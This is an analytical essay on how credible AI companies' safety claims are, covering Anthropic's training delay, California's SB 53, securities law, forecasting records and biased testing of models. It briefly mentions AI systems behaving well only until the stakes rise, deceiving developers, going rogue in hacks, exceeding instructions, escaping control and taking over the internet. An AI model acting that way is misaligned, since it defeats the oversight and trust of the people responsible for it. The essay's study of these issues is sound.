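On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and other work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

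Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports results from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a much longer slowdown. In that model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of its length, largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

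The delay can be a strong signal of sincerity even if it does little for the public, because the strength of the signal depends on what the company gives up. But if research continues, Anthropic also gives up less than six weeks of progress. Moving 100 people to safety work may be the larger sacrifice, since they can't work on the next product while they do it.

A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next few weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. In that case, the delay would have required almost no sacrifice from either a sincere or an insincere company. Another reader replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it.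 This is a tied-hands argument, because Amodei named the stage of training and the months, which gave Anthropic's staff a claim they could contradict.

A third reader argued that a lab that wants to build AI before less careful rivals should go neither too fast nor slower than everyone else. Such a lab would choose a modest delay. A lab that only wanted to look careful would do the same, so the delay does little to distinguish them.

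The other measure is a waiting period. Lotz (2026) reports, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. This is closest to an installment cost because it recurs with each new model. Lifland expects the waiting period to matter more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic maintains it throughout the period of fastest progress. It would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

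However, Amodei describes the waiting period as an experiment, so Anthropic could end it without clearly breaking its word. He also recommends that the law require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the same two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. A company would accept a shorter wait alone than it asked of everyone whether it sincerely feared falling behind reckless rivals or mainly wanted to limit its own losses.

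### Resignations that cost money

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is the clearest case of an individual giving up money to issue a warning. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Coxon said he therefore had nothing more to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This answers, in his case, the suspicion that warnings are a way to sell shares.

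The resignation fits Spence's condition well. Shares are worth less to someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within a few years and who may not live to spend the money. A sincere person therefore gives up less of value by leaving than an insincere one. Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. They may have given up future pay, but they kept what they had earned.

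Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, where he worked before, and OpenAI could benefit from bad news about Anthropic. But he criticized both companies, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Skeptics can also say that he gained a large audience and good prospects elsewhere, or that he may simply have disliked a job he had held for four months.

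Giving up the shares supports a forecast more than an accusation, because he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors but worried about what pressure to race would do in the future. The sacrifice shows that he was sincere, but not that he knew about any particular danger that outsiders didn't.

Outsiders also hear mainly about the people who leave. If 5,000 people work on AI and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming frightened enough to quit despite having a lot to lose, about five will quit even if the fear is groundless. The share of well-informed staff who leave this way would be better evidence than any one departure. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, publicly supported some of Coxon's claims and added that more senior employees are more concerned. Marks kept his job, so his statement is weaker evidence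 of sincerity than a resignation, but it suggests that Coxon's fear was not unusual inside the company.

### How penalties limit exaggeration

A penalty for false statements can do for words what a lost sale does for actions. Kartik adds one to Sobel and Crawford's model of a claimant who wants the audience to overestimate a risk. If the true risk is t, the claimant says m and the audience acts on a, then

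claimant's loss = (a − t − b)² + k(m − t)².

As before, b is the stake, and k is the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a tiny exaggeration brings almost no penalty, and nearly everyone exaggerates.

Take a stake of 0.25, at which unsupported claims convey nothing, and a penalty strength of 1. A claimant whose true risk is 0.20 says 0.40. The audience expects this and acts on 0.20. The claimant has paid for an exaggeration that fooled nobody, but it can't safely stop, because an audience that heard 0.20 would act on 0.06. For claims below the top of the scale, the audience recovers the true risk with the formula

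t = m − (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b)).

Claimants with higher risks have to make higher claims to stand out, until they reach the top of the scale. In this example, everyone whose true risk is above 0.66 claims a risk of 1, and the audience acts on their average true risk, 0.83.

| Strength of penalty (k) | What a claimant with a true risk of 0.20 says | True risks that the audience can work out exactly | Audience acts on, after a claim of 1 |
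|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything | None | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | Below 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.40 | Below 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.26 | Below 0.90 | 0.95 |

In Kartik's example, claims stop being informative at a stake of 0.25 without a penalty, and at 0.25 + k with one. A penalty can make claims useful even if it doesn't stop people from lying.

A developer that wants to keep its audience calm has the opposite incentive, to understate risk. With a penalty strength of 1, a developer whose true risk is 0.80 claims 0.60, and every developer whose true risk is below 0.34 claims 0. The audience can correct a claim of moderate risk to recover the exact true value, but it can infer from a claim of 0 only that the true risk is below 0.34.

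Kartik also considers claimants who can avoid the penalty by staying silent or being vague. In the equilibrium he describes, the audience assumes the worst about silence and treats a vague claim as if the value in its range least favorable to the claimant were true. A developer that wants to keep its audience calm and puts the risk "between 0.1 and 0.5" would be treated as if it had said 0.5, so it would gain nothing by being vague. Real audiences are often less suspicious, so claimants can still use vagueness to avoid the penalty.

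To penalize a false statement, a court would need a way to establish that it is false. The court can check a company's claim that it ran a test against the company's records, but it can't look up the true probability of a catastrophe. Legal penalties are therefore likely to add the most credibility to claims about tests, incidents and procedures.

### California's ban on false statements

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the first American state law of its kind to take effect. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), forbids a frontier developer, meaning one whose model takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids frontier developers with more than $500 million in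 yearly revenue to mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety policies.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The ban applies equally to false alarms and false reassurances on these subjects.

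An exception covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is safe therefore has a defense only if that belief was reasonable. The reasonableness requirement matters because a stake in the conclusion can bias sincere people. Its effect will depend on how courts judge forecasts that even independent experts disagree about.

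The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies this penalty only to the larger developers, though the ban also covers smaller ones. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception during the bill's passage.

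In Kartik's model, the penalty keeps growing with the size of the lie, but SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation. If a false reassurance brought a developer $50 million in sales, the state would have to prove 50 violations to cancel the gain, and more if the developer expected to escape detection some of the time. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* also mentions the loss of customers' goodwill, which could easily cost a large developer more than the fine.

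A reader of the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, where companies can legally say nothing and a careless sentence might break the law. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and the results, by the time they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years so investigators can check it.

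SB 53 proved narrow in its first large test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's models, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Under the law's definitions, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report incidents in which a catastrophic risk has led to harm, or in which a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

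In mid-November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. These are allegations, and public nuisance is a much older legal ground than SB 53. But the suit already makes false reassurances riskier, because other developers now know that the state will investigate and sue over them.

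Laws in other states may add to that cost. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety policies and incident reporting for the most advanced models.

### What selling shares changed

Anthropic faced much larger potential penalties once it sold shares to the public on November 19. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares, contains an untrue statement of a material fact or an omission that makes it misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the price the buyers paid (capped at the offering price), and the company can reduce them by showing that something else caused the fall.

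The offering raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). If exposing a false safety claim pushed the shares 10% below the offering price, buyers could seek up to about $8.1 billion in damages, or 8,100 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. These damages also grow with the lie's effect on the share price, which makes them closer to Kartik's model than a capped fine is.

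Later statements, including Amodei's November essay, fall instead under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, which bans material falsehoods in connection with buying or selling shares. Investors who sue must show that the speaker made the false statement knowingly or recklessly. A willful violation can bring a person up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine, and a company a fine of up to $25 million.

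Securities law protects forecasts and opinions more than statements of fact. A 1995 statute shields many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, though not those made in an initial public offering. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, but can still mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. Amodei's belief that AI companies can make the risks very small is an opinion about the future, whereas his statement that Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January is a claim of fact, and the listing increased the potential penalty for getting it wrong.

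Securities law protects investors, so it barely covers dangers to the public that would not affect the share price. It also encourages companies to warn about almost everything, since a shareholder can't easily complain about a risk that the company described in advance. A careful lawyer would put a warning of catastrophe in the prospectus of a safe AI company as well as a dangerous one, so such a warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

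### Protecting employees who report a lie

A penalty deters lying only if someone is likely to expose the lie, and employees are often best placed to do so. A small increase in each employee's willingness to report can greatly increase the company's risk of exposure. Suppose 50 employees know that a safety claim is false and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 39%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 92%. Real employees influence one another, so the true effect could be smaller.

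SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that they can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain other employees. Steptoe adds that employees who suffer retaliation can sue. According to PolicyRisk's summary, large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, and courts can shift the burden of proof to the employer and award attorney's fees. Before the bill passed, legislators removed protections for contractors, who may also know about a company's tests.

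The listing added federal protections. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars public companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected securities fraud. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their tips lead to penalties above $1 million. The reward gives the informant a stake in the accusation, but the commission must establish a violation before it pays.

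Protected employees risk less by reporting, so a report is weaker evidence of sincerity than an unprotected resignation. This matters little if the employee hands over documents that investigators can check. An employee like Coxon, who fears where the industry is heading but has seen no violation, might have no specific danger to report. SB 53's list of recipients also does not include the public. Employee reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general will produce only a yearly anonymized summary of them, starting in 2027.

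## Track records and reputation

A company or researcher can lose the audience's trust by making a false claim, even one that breaks no law. This gives anyone who expects to make more claims a reason to be honest. It also gives a dishonest claimant a reason to earn trust now and exploit it later.

### Truthful until it matters

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an audience that must decide whether to trust a claimant whose motives it doesn't know. The claimant is either honest or strategic, and a strategic claimant wants the opposite of what the audience wants. A strategic claimant may still tell the truth on small matters to earn the audience's trust, then deceive it on a large one, which Sobel calls cashing in on a reputation.

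Suppose the audience is initially 50% confident that the claimant is honest. An honest claimant always tells the truth, and a strategic one tells it 80% of the time. Each confirmed claim multiplies the odds of honesty by 1.25, so five confirmed claims raise the audience's confidence to about 75% and ten raise it to about 90%. If a strategic claimant imitates an honest one perfectly, the audience's confidence stays at 50% however long the record gets.

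How closely a strategic claimant imitates an honest one depends on what it gains. Suppose each small truth costs it 1, because it passes up a profitable lie, and one large lie would earn it 20. Ten truths cost 10, so the reputation is worth building. If the large lie would earn only 8, the claimant does better to take its small profits from the start, and its record soon gives it away. A clean record is therefore least reassuring when the next claim matters far more than all the earlier ones combined, as a claim about catastrophe does. A developer whose benchmark scores and bug reports have always checked out has earned trust mainly about benchmark scores and bugs. (The same problem arises with AI systems that might behave well only until the stakes rise.)

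Honest people also make mistakes. If honest claimants are right 95% of the time and strategic ones 80%, ten correct claims in a row raise the audience's confidence that a claimant is honest from 50% to only 85%. A single error then lowers it to 58%, and it takes about eight more correct claims to make up for that error.

### Why an honest expert may shade the truth

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that an adviser may mislead an audience even when their interests are identical. Suppose danger and safety are equally likely, and the adviser has private evidence that points to the right answer 75% of the time. The audience thinks she is equally likely to be unbiased or an alarmist who would warn whatever the evidence showed. Everyone later learns whether the danger was real.

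When an adviser says "safe", the audience becomes 100% confident that she is unbiased, even if she turns out to be wrong, because only an unbiased adviser would say it. If she warns instead, that confidence falls to 20% when the warning is wrong and to 43% when it is right. It falls even after a correct warning because alarmists give more than half of the correct warnings.

An unbiased adviser will accept this loss if the present decision is important enough, but she also wants the audience to listen next time. By Morris's formulas, if the alarmist cares equally about present and future decisions, the unbiased adviser stops reliably telling the truth once future decisions matter to her about 12 times as much as the present one. If they matter enough, the audience learns nothing from her advice. She is therefore most likely to shade her advice on questions that look minor at the time, which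 could include the early signs of a serious problem.

Experts have reason to play down different findings depending on which bias their audience suspects. A researcher whose colleagues look down on "doomers" has a reason to soften a warning, while one in the safety community, whose colleagues are on guard against excuses for AI companies, has a reason to play down good news, which makes the risk sound worse. The two could be looking at the same evidence. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, add that in some circumstances unbiased experts will deliberately take the provocative position for the sake of their reputation.

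If the audience suspects bias in both directions, Morris expects messages to cluster in the middle. Some people who put the risk of extinction at 5% or 10% may have picked that number to avoid looking biased to either side, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

In Morris's model, reputation also helps the audience learn whom to trust and can make the alarmist exaggerate less, so its overall effect can be good or bad. An adviser is less likely to shade her advice if she values telling the truth for its own sake. If she can later prove what she saw, concern for her reputation can also keep her honest, which is a reason for researchers to keep dated records of their evidence.

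### Scoring forecasts

Counting errors is fairer to an honest forecaster than guessing at motives. The most common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance, and says so, expects a score of

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

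Saying 50% or 10% instead would raise the expected score to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this one "proper" because forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

The expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the exaggeration (0.2² = 0.04), the form Kartik gave to lying costs. How well it deters exaggeration depends on how much the forecaster cares about the score. An executive or campaigner who gains more from alarm than from accuracy will still exaggerate, but the exaggeration will show in their scores over many questions.

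Scoring forecasts also requires probabilities. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Few commentators are this open about their errors. But without probabilities, readers can't tell whether a hit rate of 48% reflects good judgment on bold predictions or poor judgment on easy ones.

### How worried and skeptical forecasters have done

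The largest test of forecasters on existential risk ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance.

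By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the 169 participants did. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
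| Its score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results favor the more worried group, but they probably all reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. The experts were further off on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change.

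Respondents to a second survey were more worried. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of the 421 respondents saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They expected leading AI companies to have annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Respondents who expected AI that could do every job by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

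Respondents' median forecast for the top score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 62%, but the best model scored 82%. Many had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. At least in this case, they overestimated companies' reluctance to report danger.

The best-known forecast of AI danger is AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion,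 and it reached about $20 billion. The estimate depends partly on method, since averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of their categories would have given 75% in February. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considers less central.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their view again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution to its own development five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this much acceleration below 4%. Their forecasts of the pace had been too slow, but it is hard to put much trust in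 their precise dates when this outcome was so unlikely under their own model.

Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the AI 2027 models before publication and concluded that AI able to replace the best programmers would take longer to arrive. The scenario's authors moved toward this view during 2025, then moved back in early 2026. FutureSearch now says that many of the scenario's specific predictions look "scarily close" to reality.

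Many other skeptics did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted a similar result in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

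By Todd's count, company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic about the speed of progress, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. This result favors Todd's own position, since he has long argued that very capable AI may come soon. But he also scored his own predictions, and in both of his clear misses he had expected slower progress than occurred.

Anthropic has made a larger forecast that can soon be checked, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6% but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. Lifland and colleagues now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If Anthropic meant roughly that level of capability, its date will probably prove somewhat early.

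Grades can also go out of date quickly. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It found AI revenue well below the essay's figure of about $100 billion a year, but according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that rate by July.

### Promises kept and broken

Companies build a track record through their promises as well as their predictions. In 2023, AI companies began making voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and sharing information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Because the scores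 rely on public information, a company that protects its weights well but discloses little about its methods would score badly.

The same study describes an earlier review by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who asked the first seven signatories what they had done to keep their promises. She found evidence of adversarial testing, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Keeping a promise to publish test results is better evidence of a developer's reliability than keeping a promise to test, because a developer may want its product tested anyway, whereas publishing the results can hurt it.

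At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks from their most advanced models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully done so, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group campaigns for stricter rules, so the finding helps its case, but anyone can check whether a company has published a policy. By July 2026, Meta and xAI had published fuller policies, although the Future of Life Institute objected that the policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

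A company can also protect its record by changing a promise before having to keep it. The same index recommended that Anthropic reverse changes it made in the third version of its safety policy. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company that starts out caring about safety comes under pressure to maximize profit, because it needs investors' money to stay at the frontier. If so, promises a company made when it was small are weak evidence of what it will do now.

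### Have AI developers cried wolf?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs, and held back the full version because it feared people would use it to write fake news and spam. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, published the full model that November, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Skeptics have cited the episode ever since as proof that developers exaggerate. Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped create GPT-2.

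A warning that something will happen by a certain date is false if it doesn't happen by then. Developers have rarely made such definite predictions. They have mostly said that something could happen, and a year without incident doesn't disprove that.

| Warning | Claim | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | People could misuse the full GPT-2 | Looks overstated for that model |
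| Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, May 2023 | AI poses a risk of extinction | Gave no date, so still open |
| Amodei to the US Senate, July 2023 | Substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply the missing steps for biological attacks | Largely borne out on capability, by the companies' own ratings; no publicly known attack |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Mythos Preview can find and exploit serious software flaws | Described an existing ability that others could partly check |
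| Amodei, September 2026 | A more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Comes due between March and September 2027 |

The critics have a reasonable case on GPT-2. Developers have since released far stronger models, so OpenAI's threshold for alarm was low. OpenAI also set up a profit-making arm a month after the announcement, which gave it a commercial reason to look powerful. In its defense, OpenAI called withholding the full model an experiment, and it reversed the decision based on the evidence, publishing the model and reporting that little had gone wrong. A company that only wanted to look dangerous would have had less reason to do that.

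Amodei's 2023 warning has held up better. In 2025 OpenAI raised its rating of its models' biological risk to "High" and Anthropic brought in stricter safeguards. The worried forecasters in Epoch AI's survey had given OpenAI's change only a 30% chance. But the companies made these assessments themselves. The absence of an attack is also hard to interpret, because the safeguards may have prevented one or the danger may have been smaller than Amodei thought. Outsiders could learn more from how many serious attempts the safeguards blocked, or from places where nobody took precautions.

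Whether a run of unfulfilled warnings should count against a developer depends on the probability it assigned to each one. Suppose a developer warns whenever it sees a 10% chance of serious harm. Even if it judges every case correctly, the chance that none of its first ten warnings comes true is 35%. If it had put each chance at 50%, the probability of ten misses in a row would be only 0.1%, and the audience should stop believing it. A developer that states no probability avoids this test, but it can't claim much credit when a warning comes true.

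### What a record can show about extinction

Nobody can build a record of correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be left to score the predictions. For the same reason, proper scoring rules, which normally give forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs, fail for extinction. A forecaster who believes extinction has a 10% chance will be scored only if it doesn't happen, and in that case a forecast of 0% gets the best score.

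The alternative is to judge people by their nearer-term forecasts and hope that the skill carries over. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. This may change as more questions are resolved, but for now near-term accuracy is little help in judging who is right about extinction.

A track record on AI in particular can still support one part of the argument. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will far surpass humans by 2040, a 40% chance that it would then escape control, and a 30% chance that this would kill everyone. The product is 10.8%. A skeptic who puts the same chances at 30%, 5% and 10% gets 0.15%. If the events of 2025 and 2026 persuade the skeptic to accept the 90%, that total rises to 0.45%. The worried forecaster's total is still 24 times as high, because being right about the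 speed of progress is little evidence of whether people could control the result.

Forecasts about control need their own track records, on questions such as how often AI agents will exceed their instructions or how quickly developers will notice. Some projects have people who disagree choose such questions together. AI may also help. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their accuracy declines on less ordinary ones, including conditional forecasts of what would happen if some other event came first.

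More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

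## Tests and thresholds fixed in advance

A forecaster can build an excellent record by leaving out the misses, and researchers can do the same with test results. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests for a danger that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher publishes only a positive result, it will seem to readers to have had just a 5% chance of arising by luck.

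Readers who know that a claimant ran 20 tests can correct for them by requiring each test to meet a significance threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%. This brings the chance of at least one false positive back down to about 5%. Pre-registration means publishing the hypothesis, the test and the decision rule before anyone knows the result, so readers can see how many tests to correct for.

### How the set-up decides the answer

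Anyone who tests an AI model has to choose the prompt, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets and the score that counts as dangerous. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each hacking task on any one attempt, and the tester calls a model dangerous if it solves more than half of the tasks. With one attempt per task, the model solves about 20% of them and looks safe. With ten attempts per task, it solves about 89% of them at least once and counts as dangerous. Both scores are accurate, and the relevant one depends on how many attempts a real attacker would get. If a lab sees both scores before it settles on the number of attempts, it can choose the number that gives the verdict it prefers.

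Trying several set-ups has a similar effect. If a fair test would expose a dangerous model 80% of the time, a lab that tries five independent set-ups has a 67% chance of finding at least one in which the model looks safe. Real set-ups test the same model, often with the same questions, so the true figure would be lower.

A lab can also get a reassuring result by not trying hard to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year of its safety policy in the policy's public log. Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

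A critic has the same freedom in the other direction. If a model misbehaves in 5% of the scenarios a critic might invent, trying 50 gives the critic a 92% chance of finding at least one alarming transcript. The transcript shows that the behavior is possible, but readers can't tell how common it is without the results of the other 49 scenarios.

How much it matters to fix tests in advance depends on the claim. A model that has written one working attack on a hardened system can write such attacks, however many times it failed first. But whether a model tends to deceive its users depends on how often it does, so the attempts that failed to provoke deception are part of the evidence.

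### What registration did in medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a benefit on their main outcome. From 2000, researchers had to declare the main outcome in a public registry in advance, and only two of the 25 later trials (8%) showed a benefit on that outcome. Twelve of those 25 showed a benefit on some other measure of heart health. Without the registry, researchers could have presented that measure as the main one.

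This was a comparison of two periods, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Standard care for heart disease had improved, making it harder for new treatments to outperform it, and researchers may already have tested the most promising drugs.

Psychologists have gone a step further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers collect any data. Neither the researchers nor the journal can then drop the study because the result is disappointing. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of 152 standard psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports.

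Researchers chose which format to use, and they may have picked registered reports for ideas they doubted. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, sometimes because the first result looked suspicious. Even among the registered reports that tested a new idea, only about half supported it. Some of the gap between the two formats could reflect a difference in the hypotheses, but it is hard to believe that the hypotheses in standard papers are right 96% of the time.

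### An honest test that serves its designer

Registration stops a claimant from hiding a result or moving the cut-off, but the claimant can still choose a test that favors its conclusion. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed how much a claimant can gain this way even if it must publish the design and the result. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate and gets a judge to convict 60% of defendants, although both know that only 30% are guilty.

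The same numbers can be applied to AI. Suppose 30 of 100 models are safe, and a regulator will allow a model's release only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no test, the regulator blocks all 100. With a perfect test, it allows 30. A developer who wants as many releases as possible does better with a test that passes all 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A model that passes is then exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the regulator allows 60 releases.

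The regulator gains nothing from this test. By setting a 50% bar, it treats blocking a safe model as being as bad as releasing an unsafe one. Without the test it blocks 30 safe models, and with the test it releases 30 unsafe ones. This happens even though nobody has lied or hidden anything and the regulator has interpreted each result correctly.

A regulator can get a better test by demanding more:

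| Probability of safety the regulator demands | Share of unsafe models the developer's test passes | Models released, out of 100 | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3/7 | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 1/7 | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 1/21 | about 33 | about 3 |

A regulator whose true bar is 50% would therefore benefit from announcing a bar of 75%. But if a test left the probability at 60%, the regulator would be tempted to allow the release anyway, which is harder to do when the 75% bar is written into law.

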